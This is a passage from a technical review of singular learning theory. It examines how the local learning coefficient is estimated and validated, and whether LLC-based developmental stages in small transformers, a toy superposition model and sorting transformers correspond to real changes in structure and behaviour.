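If the loss is quadratic at the distances the samples reach, the estimator adds nothing to older methods, because it only summarizes the curvatures, which the Fisher information already contains. Ji and colleagues point out that the only way to find out whether it measures anything more is to compute both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation. They evaluate both on each set of samples, and the difference between the two averages is the part that curvature does not explain.

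### Tests against known answers

Lau and colleagues first supported their estimator with accurate results on two-parameter toy models and stable results on larger networks whose true coefficients were unknown. Deep linear networks are the most realistic networks for which mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, therefore tested the estimator on 545 randomly generated deep linear networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters. A later version of Lau and colleagues' paper reports the same experiments, so the two papers together provide only one validation.

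For each network, the researchers drew random matrices, reduced the rank of some of them, and used the network's own outputs as training data, so the true solution was known. They ran the sampler at that solution in one test and at a solution found by ordinary training in another. Both sets of estimates were close to the theoretical values at all network sizes. The papers plot the relative errors but give no overall figure. The researchers tuned the settings once for each size class. As the networks grew from 1,000 to 100 million parameters, they had to cut the step size from 5×10⁻⁷ to 2×10⁻⁸ and lengthen the chains from 10,000 to 50,000 steps. Some chains still diverged, and others had a low MALA acceptance rate, which suggests that their estimates are poor.

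The exact formula gives the smallest LLC among the best solutions, while each sampler run started at one random solution and measured the LLC there. Furman and Lau expect the two values to be close but do not know that they are.

The chains were also too short for γ to have much influence, so their length limited how far the samples spread. In 50,000 steps of size 2×10⁻⁸, random noise moves a parameter with no effect on the loss by only about 0.03, whereas γ = 1 would allow it to spread by about 1. The estimates were still accurate, probably because the loss was steep in the directions that mattered. The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, and large inputs make the output sensitive to small changes in the matrices. A language model may have many directions with intermediate curvature, in which case the estimates would depend more on chain length.

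The true LLC of nonlinear networks is unknown, so Furman and Lau could check only whether the choice of sampler affects the estimate. They compared SGLD with MALA in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. Small batches are therefore unlikely to distort the result in that network. Both estimates could still differ from the true LLC, and Furman and Lau think this question will stay open until mathematicians can derive exact values for nonlinear networks.

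Furman and Lau also checked whether the estimate, like the exact LLC, stays the same under a change of coordinates. Dividing the weights of one ReLU layer by a positive number α and multiplying those of the next layer by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The estimate stayed constant as they varied α over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to give the sampler a different step size for each layer, calculated by hand from the known α. In a real network nobody knows the right correction in advance, and without one the sampler treats a distance of 0.1 as equally large in every layer.

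For the loss (ab−1)² from the previous section, the exact LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the curvature across the valley is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. With τr² = 0.1, the quadratic formula gives estimates of 0.14 and 0.48. So the estimated LLC could rise if training shifted weight from one layer to another without changing what the network does.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

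The most serious objection to tracking the LLC during training is that its definition requires a local minimum, and checkpoints midway through training usually aren't local minima. A sampler that favours low loss will move from such a checkpoint to points with lower loss. The average loss of its samples can then be below the checkpoint's, which makes the estimate negative, even though the exact LLC can't be negative.

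*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) reports the problem in a network with 20,601 parameters, trained to satisfy the heat equation. Barajas-Solano used a different sampler and a fixed set of 256 data points, so random batches did not cause it. Late in training, the estimates settled at about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed he tried. The estimates at earlier checkpoints were smaller, but he cautions against reading this as lower complexity, because the samples there included parameter settings with a lower loss than the checkpoint.

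A slope at the checkpoint can make the estimate negative. Stronger localization (a larger γ) removes the negative value but also shrinks the contribution of other directions. For example, suppose that near the checkpoint the loss changes by v²/2 + 0.01u when two parameters move by v and u. The checkpoint is at a minimum for v but on a gentle slope for u. With nβ = 100, the v direction contributes 50/(100 + γ), and the slope subtracts 1/γ. The estimate is −0.50 for γ = 1, 0.35 for γ = 10, and 0.24 for γ = 100. The v direction should contribute 0.5, so a positive and stable estimate can still be wrong by a wide margin.

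Hoogland and colleagues discuss the objection and cite the deep linear networks, where the estimator recovered the right value at solutions found by training, which may not be exact minima. This supports using the estimator at the end of training but gives little support for using it earlier, since those solutions were probably very close to a minimum. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who tracked small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) throughout training and found that the estimates behaved sensibly away from minima. The estimates changed suddenly when a network switched from one way of encoding its input to another. Hoogland and colleagues also report that their own estimates were stable at every checkpoint once localization was strong enough.

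All of this is empirical, and Hoogland and colleagues call the lack of a theoretical explanation an open problem. They suggest that the estimator might be giving the LLC of a loss other than the training loss, one for which the current checkpoint really is a critical point.

One can also choose a loss that the checkpoint minimizes. When Furman and Lau tracked the LLC during training, they replaced the correct outputs in the dataset with the checkpoint's own outputs. The checkpoint then fits the data perfectly, so no sampled model can have a lower loss. They applied this to deep linear networks that learn in steps, with the rank of the map they compute rising at each step. The estimated LLC rose each time the training loss dropped. Ji and colleagues do much the same for language models. They measure how far a changed model's predictions diverge from the checkpoint's, instead of the loss on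 the actual next token.

This answers the objection but changes what the estimate measures. The estimate no longer depends on the correct answers, only on how tightly the model's present predictions constrain its parameters. Hoogland and colleagues instead sampled with the ordinary loss on real text, so the objection still applies to the estimates they used to identify stages. In particular, part of a rise in their curve could come from the slope levelling off as training proceeds, with no change in degeneracy.

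### Why researchers compare estimates

Estimates can be negative even at a true minimum if the chain moves to a lower one nearby. Lau and colleagues recommend smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ, but note that the first two can leave the neighbourhood unexplored and a larger γ can outweigh the loss. Barajas-Solano adjusted a different setting, the assumed size σ of the errors in the equation, which acts much like a temperature. He rejected σ = 0.01 because it often gave negative estimates, and adopted σ = 1, which gave slightly lower estimates than σ = 0.1. He says it is not obvious whether this choice makes the LLC too high or too low.

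Most researchers therefore put little weight on the absolute value. Lau and colleagues estimate an LLC of around 1,000 for an image classifier with 1.9 million parameters. This is far below half the parameter count, as one would expect from the theory, but a coarse scale of measurement would also produce a low number. They find it more useful to compare models under identical settings. They trained an image classifier called ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (how much of the previous step each training step carries over). Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not be used to distinguish them. The estimated LLC was lower for higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum, and networks with lower estimates were also more accurate on new images. The pattern held across five random seeds, after they manually removed a few runs with negative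 or divergent estimates.

Comparing estimates can cancel errors that they all share. Hoogland and colleagues strengthen this effect by giving the sampler the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. The theory assumes independent examples, but their loss averages over overlapping stretches of the same sequence, so they tested whether this choice mattered. In the regression model, using a loss closer to the theory gave the same ranking of the selected checkpoints, although the value for the last one was noticeably different.

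The errors do not always cancel. Suppose one checkpoint has a single curved direction with μ = 1 and a later one has two directions with μ = 0.001. The exact LLC rises from 0.5 to 1. At τr² = 100, the estimate instead falls from 0.50 to 0.09, while at τr² = 1,000,000 it rises from 0.50 to 1.00. The reversal occurs even with the same settings at both checkpoints, because the settings determine which directions count toward the estimate. A turning point in an LLC curve is therefore more convincing if it appears at several scales. Ji and colleagues make this easy to check for the quadratic part of the estimate by computing the curvatures of each component of a model at every checkpoint. The formula then gives the result for any temperature without further sampling.

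## What counts as a developmental stage

Hoogland and colleagues borrow an idea from Bayesian statistics when they divide training at the points where the LLC curve levels off. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner can provably jump from one region of parameters to another as the amount of data grows. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, so whether the stages are real depends partly on how much of the theory applies to it.

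### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), which gives every parameter setting a weight before any data arrive. After n data points, it multiplies the weight of each setting by exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on those points. The free energy of a region W is the negative logarithm of the total weight in it:

F_n(W) = −log ∫_W exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F_n), where F_n is the region's free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy has the largest share. If one region's free energy is 5 lower than another's, it is about 150 times as probable.

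Watanabe proved that, for large n,

F_n(W) = nL_n(w\*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where w\* is the best setting in the region, and λ and m are its LLC and multiplicity. The terms with λ and m are the same as in the formula for message length, and they come from the volume law in the same way, by setting ε to 1/n.

The first term is a penalty for inaccuracy and the second is a penalty for complexity. Doubling the data doubles the first penalty but adds only 0.69λ to the second. With little data, a simple region can therefore hold most of the posterior probability despite its higher loss. As n grows, a more complex region with a lower loss eventually holds more. Chen, Lau and colleagues call this change a Bayesian phase transition in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). The critical sample size is the number of data points at which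 the two regions have equal posterior probability.

### Pentagons and hexagons

The toy model of superposition, a network that Nelson Elhage and others introduced in 2022, is small enough to test the formula on. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, the network compresses six numbers to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Only one of the six is nonzero at a time, with a random value between 0 and 1. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the input, W is a 2×6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, so there are 18 parameters. Each column of W can be drawn as an arrow in the plane that represents one input number, and the six arrows show most of what the network has learned.

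Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. The 6-gon represents all six inputs. For these two solutions, the LLC is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions count at the 6-gon and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary a little without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 14/2 = 7.

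The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and the 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819. With only the two leading terms, their free energies are:

| Data points n | 5-gon | 6-gon | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 5-gon |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | 6-gon |

The tie occurs when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. That ratio is 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73, so n ≈ 445.

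Chen and colleagues predict 601 instead, because they add a constant for the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This prior makes long arrows less probable, and the hexagon's arrows are longer, which adds 2.75 to the difference in free energy. The change is fairly gradual. If these were the only two regions, the pentagon's share of the posterior would fall from 90% at about 480 data points to 10% at about 720.

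To test the prediction, they drew posterior samples at a range of dataset sizes n, with ten datasets per size, and sorted the samples by number of corners. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between n = 600 and n = 700.

This agreement is less secure than it looks, because the paper is inconsistent about a factor of two. It defines the model's probabilities by exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error plus a constant, but it uses the full squared error as the loss in the formula. One can check this with the 5-gon, which outputs zero for the input it ignores. That input is active one-sixth of the time and its mean square is 1/3, so ignoring it adds 1/18, or 0.056, to the squared error, most of the listed loss of 0.06874. Halving the losses moves the tie from 445 to about 1,010, and the prediction that includes the prior from 601 to about 1,317, twice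 what Chen and colleagues observed.

The description of the sampling refers to the probabilities with the ½. If the sampler instead used the full squared error, the predicted sample size still agrees with the experiment. Otherwise the prediction is off by a factor of two, possibly because the constant leaves out how steep the loss is around each polygon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these lower-order terms are not well understood. The experiment still shows the posterior moving from a simpler region to a more complex and accurate one as data accumulate, so only the predicted sample size is in doubt.

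### The plateau procedure

The solution of a transformer with 3 million parameters is too complex to draw as six arrows, so Hoogland and colleagues use a four-step procedure to look for changes in the LLC curve instead.

1. Estimate the LLC at many checkpoints.
2. Lightly smooth the curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to noisy points.
3. Calculate the slope of the smoothed curve with respect to the logarithm of training time.
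4. Mark a plateau wherever the slope is closest to zero, provided it is below a small threshold.

Hoogland and colleagues define a developmental stage as the period of change between two successive plateaus, and their procedure found five in their language model. The term can be confusing after the toy model, where the network stays near one polygon for a while and then moves quickly to another, because "stage" here refers to the change and not to the pauses. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger models to change more gradually, with only brief pauses.

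The stage boundaries depend on the time scale and the amount of smoothing. The slope with respect to log time is the slope per step multiplied by the step number. If the LLC estimate rises steadily by 1 every 1,000 steps, its slope is 1 at step 1,000 but 50 at step 50,000, so the same rate of change can count as flat early in training and steep later. Too little smoothing leaves random peaks and troughs that add boundaries because their slope is zero, while too much merges separate changes. The procedure also marks a boundary at the top of a sharp peak, where the slope is zero, even though the network never stopped changing.

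Almost any wavy curve can be divided into stages. Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions in training runs with different random seeds, so the boundaries are unlikely to be just noise. In the toy model, a boundary separates two different ways of solving the task, but the similarity across seeds doesn't show that the same is true in these runs.

### Transitions, stages and jumps in scores

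People use "phase transition" and "stage" loosely for at least four kinds of change.

| Change | What increases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian phase transition | Number of data points | One region of parameters overtakes another in the posterior |
| Dynamical transition | Training steps | Gradient descent leaves one critical point and arrives near another |
| Developmental stage | Training steps | The LLC curve goes from one plateau to the next |
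| Jump in a test score | Usually training steps or model size | Measured performance rises sharply |

A shift in the posterior, a plateau in the LLC curve and a jump in a capability score can each occur without the others. The posterior can move to a region that gradient descent can't reach, for example because high-loss settings lie in between. The LLC curve can level off at a checkpoint far from any critical point, and an all-or-nothing score can jump while the model improves steadily. The free-energy formula covers only the Bayesian case, so using it to explain stages in a training run requires a further argument that gradient descent moves between regions in a similar way.

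### From the posterior to gradient descent

Chen and colleagues looked for such a similarity by training the toy model with stochastic gradient descent. They started 30 runs close to a 4-gon so that the network would pass through high-loss solutions. About a quarter of these runs showed a transition. Typically, the loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly and went flat again, while the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. In another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior, the flat stretches again matched the critical points they had identified, and those with a lower loss had a higher estimated LLC.

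On this basis, they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, according to which every dynamical transition in training has a Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions. They concluded that most of the transitions they saw probably have one. The analysis was inconclusive for two, whose Bayesian transitions would occur at very small n. The reverse does not hold, since they never saw gradient descent move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the main transition in the posterior.

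Gradient descent sometimes moved from the 5-gon to a variant called the 5⁺-gon, which still ignores the sixth input but always outputs that input's average value, 1/12. The 5⁺-gon has the same LLC as the 6-gon (8.5) but a higher loss (0.06180). By the formula, its share of the posterior overtakes the 5-gon's at about 1,600 data points. At that point the 6-gon holds nearly all of the posterior, and the 5⁺-gon holds less than a hundred-millionth of it. Chen and colleagues still count this crossing as an antecedent, because they require only that the two regions swap places in the ranking.

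If the loss falls and the LLC rises, the leading terms will generally be equal at some n, so an antecedent almost always exists. The hypothesis therefore amounts to little more than the claim that drops in loss come with rises in the LLC. That is a useful regularity, but it doesn't show that a change in the posterior causes gradient descent to move. In the 30 runs, n never changed, because each network trained on the same 1,000 data points throughout.

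### Skalse's criticism and the replies

The best-known critique of the theory, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), does not dispute this step. It mainly disputes that the theory explains why neural networks do well on data they haven't seen. That explanation works only if regions with a low LLC contain simple functions, and Skalse argues that nothing in the theory guarantees this.

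Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that produces polynomials. One parameter is the constant term, and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five others. Given the single data point (1, 1), he says, the LLC is lower for x⁴ than for the constant function 1, although the constant is simpler. A commenter objected that the constant has the lowest LLC. With only this data point, both functions have an LLC of 1/2, because changing the constant term always changes the prediction at x = 1. Skalse's general point, that a low LLC need not mean simplicity, doesn't depend on this example, since Lau and colleagues' model with the lookup table also supports it.

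Skalse's objection to the infinite-data limit matters more for developmental stages. According to the theory, with enough data the posterior concentrates where valleys of low loss cross, because these points have the lowest LLC. Skalse replies that a random walk along two crossing valleys can spend most of its time away from the crossing, and that the result also assumes the loss is analytic. If the limit poorly describes what happens with realistic amounts of data, comparing LLCs may not show where the posterior concentrates.

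Skalse nevertheless accepts the Bayesian picture of training, on the grounds that gradient descent is "empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling". He also thinks the theory might explain grokking, in which a network generalizes to new data long after it has fitted its training data.

The theory's supporters were more cautious on this point. In the discussion of the post, Murfet writes that he probably sees a bigger gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent than Skalse does, and that singular learning theory "is not yet a theory of deep learning". He thinks the theory is useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. He considers it an empirical question whether the large-n formulas apply, and cites the toy model as an encouraging sign. The doubt about the factor of two applies to that evidence.

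Another commenter thinks many people underestimate the difference between gradient descent and sampling from the posterior. The commenter says only this difference can explain why networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) sometimes memorize the answers when a general solution is available. Skalse answers that memorizing solutions also have some weight in the posterior, so a sampler should sometimes find them too. Settling this would require comparing how often gradient descent and posterior sampling each produce memorizing solutions.

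The formula can fail even when the learner is Bayesian. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that realistic networks have so many parameters that the formula may only become accurate with an astronomical amount of data. The formula also assumes exact degeneracies, but those in real networks are usually approximate. For the earlier loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², whose exact LLC is 1/2, the complexity term grows like ¼ log n until n reaches roughly 100 million.

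The post gives modular addition as a case where the theory fails. A different approximation, which treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one distribution, predicts the free energy for this task and agrees with experiments. The region around any single best setting of the weights does not determine the leading term of this prediction, and the term can be irrational, whereas λ is always rational.

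The post still treats the LLC estimate as meaningful, whether or not Watanabe's free-energy formula holds. In physics terms, the estimate is a heat capacity, which describes how the average loss responds to temperature. On this view, an LLC curve can reveal changes inside a network, but the formula does not explain why they happen.

### When the LLC falls

In the toy model, the estimated LLC rises at every transition. In the transformers that Hoogland and colleagues studied, it also falls during one stage of the language model and two stages of the regression model. They call the theory of these stages an open problem.

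The difficulty is that if a second region has both a lower loss and a lower LLC than the first, its leading terms in the formula are smaller at every n, so a Bayesian learner would have been there from the start, with no transition between the two. Gradient descent can reach the more complex solution first because it is closer to where training began. The stages in which the LLC falls are therefore evidence that training can visit solutions in a different order from the posterior.

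A fall in the LLC can still have a Bayesian antecedent, but only if the constants among the lower-order terms are large enough. Suppose the second region's loss is lower by 0.02 and its LLC by 1.5, but its constant is 20 higher, perhaps because the prior gives the region very little weight. The two regions then tie at about 530 data points, and beyond that the posterior moves to the second, simpler region. Nobody has calculated these constants for a transformer.

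Hoogland and colleagues note that the LLC can also fall while the loss stays the same. This lowers the free energy too and fits the common account of grokking, in which a network replaces a memorized solution with a simpler general one. Again, the formula explains why a Bayesian learner would favour the later solution but not why training found the other one first.

### A transition derived from theory

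*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) mathematically derives a transition for one part of the induction circuit, the copy head. This is the earlier of the circuit's two heads, and it records the previous token at each position. The paper's model has a single attention head and must output, at every position in a random sequence of tokens, the token before it.

The analysis starts from the Bayesian posterior over all the network's weights and averages over everything except the attention pattern. The symmetry of the task then reduces the pattern to two numbers, which measure how evenly the head attends to the whole sequence and how strongly it attends to the previous token. The resulting posterior gives the most probable combination of the two for any number of training sequences.

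How the most probable attention pattern changes depends on how the head turns its scores into weights. In softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, the weights at each position are positive and add up to 1. The posterior then has two peaks, one for even attention and one for copying. At about 300 training sequences the two are equally probable, and the most probable pattern jumps from even attention to copying. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and the move from pentagon to hexagon is a jump of the same kind.

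Linear attention uses the attention scores without softmax normalization. With very little data, the head contributes nothing. According to the theory, uniform attention starts to grow continuously from zero at about 23 sequences, which is a second-order transition. The head then shifts gradually towards copying, with no further transition.

Networks trained with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, matched these predictions closely, as did networks sampled with SGLD. Every Adam run with softmax attention reached the most probable solution, but some runs with linear attention got stuck at other solutions, and Lavie and colleagues report only the ones that didn't. These results are much stronger evidence than the toy model that gradient descent and the posterior can agree, because the theory predicts where the jump occurs for different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes.

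However, this evidence is about finished networks. Lavie and colleagues trained separate networks for each amount of data and compared the results, so the transition occurs as the dataset grows, not as training proceeds. A single network trained on plenty of data still has to get from its starting point to the copying solution, and the theory does not describe that path.

The main derivation doesn't use the LLC either. In Watanabe's formula, the penalty for a more complex solution is λ log n. In the softmax theory, the penalty for the copying pattern comes from the prior over the weights and doesn't grow with the amount of data. Such penalties are among the lower-order terms of the free-energy formula, so the terms that are hardest to calculate for a large network can determine when a transition happens.

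Fluctuations grow before a second-order transition, and an observer could in principle detect them. Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no such signal, so nothing observable beforehand would predict the start of copying in a softmax network. If training behaves the same way, an LLC estimate would have the same limitation, because it describes the area around the network's current solution. A better solution elsewhere in parameter space would not affect the estimate until the network had begun to move there.

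## Do the stages match changes in structure and behaviour?

The case for developmental stages depends on what happens inside networks while the LLC changes, because the free-energy formula doesn't establish that gradient descent moves between distinct solutions. Hoogland and colleagues examined this in two small transformers, one trained on text and the other on artificial regression problems. They used the plateau procedure to divide each model's training into five stages, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour during each stage.

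### The language model

The language model has 3.36 million parameters and two layers with eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of mixed text. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many ordinary words span several tokens.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
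| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

In LM1, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. Hoogland and colleagues counted the bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) in the training text. The resulting frequencies are the best possible predictions for a model that looks only at the current token. The bigram score is the average cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions, so a lower score means a closer match. The score reached its minimum around step 900, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

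At about the same step, the model began to use the position of tokens in the text. It has a learned vector for each position, and the researchers measured how much the loss increased when they set all these vectors to zero. The increase was negligible throughout LM1 but grew during LM2.

During LM2, the model also learned common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux" or "Python". The researchers listed such sequences by splitting the much larger vocabulary of the older language model GPT-2 into the small model's tokens, and kept the first 1,000 of each length n. The n-gram score is the model's loss on the nth token of ordinary text divided by its loss on the last token of these common sequences. Dividing the losses separates knowledge of the sequences from a general improvement at that position.

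The remaining scores follow the formation of the induction circuit. The previous-token score measures how strongly each head attends from the last token to the one before it, using 10,000 random sequences. It rose over LM3 and LM4 for two heads in the first layer. The prefix-matching score uses random sequences in which one token occurs twice, and measures whether a head attends from the second occurrence to the first. (This is the paper's description, but it is probably a slip, because an induction head should attend to the token after the first occurrence.) The score rose during LM4 for two heads in the second layer. Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which is the model's advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th, grew in the same period.

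LM5 takes up two-thirds of the training run, and the loss fell by almost as much as in LM4. None of the scores changed significantly.

### The regression model

The second transformer has two layers, this time with MLPs, and 51,717 parameters. Each input sequence contains eight examples, and each example has an input x of four random numbers and an output y. To get y, the numbers in x are weighted by a hidden vector and summed, and some noise is added. The model has to predict each y from its x and the earlier examples. It can only do this well by in-context learning, because the hidden vector is four random numbers drawn anew for each sequence. The loss is the average squared error.

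| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse on unusually large inputs, output weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | More weights go to zero, also in earlier layers |
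| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

Without any examples, the best prediction for y is zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The average squared prediction fell during LR1 and reached a minimum of 0.1, below the noise variance of 0.125, slightly after the stage ended.

Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much the model's error fell from the first example to the fourth, and from the fourth to the eighth. Both gains grew during LR2, though at first the model got better on early examples and worse on later ones. After about 23,000 steps, the gain from the fourth example to the eighth stopped growing, while the gain from the first to the fourth kept growing for the rest of training.

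In LR3 and LR4, the model continued to improve on ordinary sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, drawn with more than about three times the usual variance. At the same time, many of the weights in its final layer normalization went to zero. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, so when most of these weights are near zero, the model's prediction depends on only a few dimensions. During LR4, weights in earlier layer normalizations also went to zero, especially in the one before the first attention heads.

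### Do changes begin and end at the boundaries?

The stages cover the entire training run, so every change in the model happens during at least one of them. The division is meaningful only if changes tend to begin or end at the boundaries between them.

The boundary at step 900 of the language model's training best matches changes in structure and behaviour. The bigram score reached its minimum there, the model began to use position, and the n-gram scores began to improve. The rise in prefix matching also fits within LM4. Other changes cross the boundaries. Previous-token attention first increased in some heads in LM2 and kept rising through LM4, and the heads of the future induction circuit began to connect near the start of LM2. In the regression model, the output weights began to shrink before the end of LR2, and no boundary marks the temporary setback on later examples within LR2. Hoogland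 and colleagues acknowledge that LR2 and LR3 may contain further substages.

The evidence is also weaker because the researchers found the stages first and then searched for changes that coincided with them. Someone who tries enough measures will find a few that match almost any division of a training run. The induction scores are less open to this objection, because Olsson and colleagues had already used them to describe the same circuit. A stricter test would fix the measures in advance, along with how close a change must be to a boundary to count as a match. It would then check whether the LLC boundaries in new runs match more changes than randomly placed boundaries do.

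No known change in structure or behaviour matches LM5 or LR5. For LR5, the change in the LLC may be too small to interpret. When the researchers repeated the estimate at the same checkpoints with different random numbers in the sampler, the results had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The LLC rises by 3.56 in LR5, which is less than this standard deviation, and falls by 44.1 in LR4, which is about ten times the standard deviation. Using the same random numbers at every checkpoint cancels some of this error, but it is unclear how much.

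LM5 is harder to explain as noise. The loss fell by 0.34 nats, so the model was clearly learning something. It may have acquired many pieces of knowledge, each too small to affect the scores. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus. On this view, a model can keep acquiring abilities during a long stretch without a boundary.

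### Other seeds and a one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues compared five training runs of each model, each with different starting parameters and batch order. All five regression runs had the stages LR1 to LR5, with little variation. This makes it less likely that the small rise in LR5 is only noise. All five language runs had LM1 to LM4, but the procedure divided LM5 further in three of them. The researchers draw no conclusions from these extra stages, because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training.

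The comparison between runs covers the loss and LLC curves, not the scores for structure and behaviour. The shape of the LLC curve recurs across runs, but the evidence that the stages match changes in structure and behaviour comes mostly from one run of each model. Variation between runs could provide a better test. If the induction circuit forms later with one seed than with another, the boundaries of LM3 and LM4 should also come later.

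A one-layer language model provides a partial check, because it cannot form an ordinary induction circuit. Its early development was almost the same as the two-layer model's. At step 900, both models reached their minimum bigram scores, began to use position and began to improve on common sequences. But the one-layer model's LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, so the procedure found an additional boundary. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why.

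The one-layer model finished learning bigrams while its LLC was falling, and the two-layer model finished at the end of a rise in its LLC. The sampler's step size and localization strength were both three times as large for the one-layer model, so the extra boundary could reflect a real difference between the models or the difference in sampler settings.

### What the curve adds to the loss

A developer already has the loss curve, so the LLC is useful only if it adds information. The regression model gives a reason to doubt that it does. The LLC estimate is nβ times the sampled models' average loss minus the checkpoint's loss, so it rises automatically if the checkpoint's loss falls and the sampled models' average loss doesn't.

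The figures for each stage show how much of the change in the LLC comes from the fall in the checkpoint's own loss. In LR2, the LLC rose by 149 and nβ was 66.7, so the gap between the sampled models' average loss and the checkpoint's loss grew by 149/66.7 = 2.23. The checkpoint's loss fell by 2.21 over the same stage, so the sampled models' average loss changed by only about 0.02. The growth in the gap and the fall in the checkpoint's loss were both 0.32 in LR1, and both 0.40 in LM4, where nβ was 21.7. These figures are approximate because the researchers measured the loss and the LLC on different samples of data.

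In these three stages, the total rise in the LLC is almost exactly the fall in the loss multiplied by a constant. At this scale of measurement, the random changes to the parameters were large enough to cancel all the model's gains from the stage. The estimate correctly reflects that the new ability depends on precise parameter values, but the loss had already shown the improvement. Hoogland and colleagues note that the start and end of LR2 are clearly visible in the loss.

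The two curves differ more in the other stages. In LR4, the loss fell by only 0.05, but the average loss of the sampled models fell by 0.71. The corresponding drops were 0.07 and 0.25 in LR3, and 0.18 and 0.25 in LM3. The LLC fell in all three stages because the model became more tolerant of changes to its parameters. The loss curve cannot show this, so for these two models the LLC adds the most information in the stages where it falls.

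Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with the curvature of the regression model's loss, measured by the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. The LLC and the curvature both increased early in LR2. From about step 20,000 the curvature decreased while the LLC continued to rise. Both then fell early in LR3, until the curvature began to increase again around step 120,000. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages.

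This is good evidence that the LLC estimate differs from ordinary measures of sharpness. It is weaker evidence that the LLC divides training more accurately, because the LLC defined the boundaries, so no other measure could have matched them better. Even a purely quadratic loss could produce the same disagreement. The steepest directions dominate the trace and the largest eigenvalues, but by Ji and colleagues' formula each curved direction contributes at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate, however steep it is. Ruling out this explanation would require applying the formula to all the curvatures at each checkpoint and comparing the result with the sampled estimate.

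### Transformers that learn to sort

A fall in the LLC is easier to study in a transformer that sorts lists, because the LLC can change while the model's answers stay the same. Researchers trained one-layer transformers without MLPs to sort lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Each model reads a list and a separator, then outputs the numbers in ascending order.

A model with one attention head reached 100% accuracy around step 100. Around step 1,000, its LLC fell while its accuracy stayed the same, and its internal matrices became more regular. The head's response to two numbers came to depend mostly on their difference and less on the numbers themselves, which is a simpler rule and sufficient for sorting.

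With two heads, the LLC also began to fall around step 1,000. When the LLC peaked, both heads covered the entire range of numbers. As it fell, each head specialized in different parts of the range. This could lower the LLC because neither head has to be precise about numbers the other handles.

The researchers varied the setup to see how closely head specialization coincides with a falling LLC. Without layer normalization, the model learned much more slowly and reached only about 90% accuracy after 60,000 steps. Its LLC peaked at step 27,000, and the heads specialized during the decline that followed. When they randomly swapped neighbouring numbers in the correct answers, the heads did not specialize and the LLC did not fall. These results support a link between specialization and the LLC.

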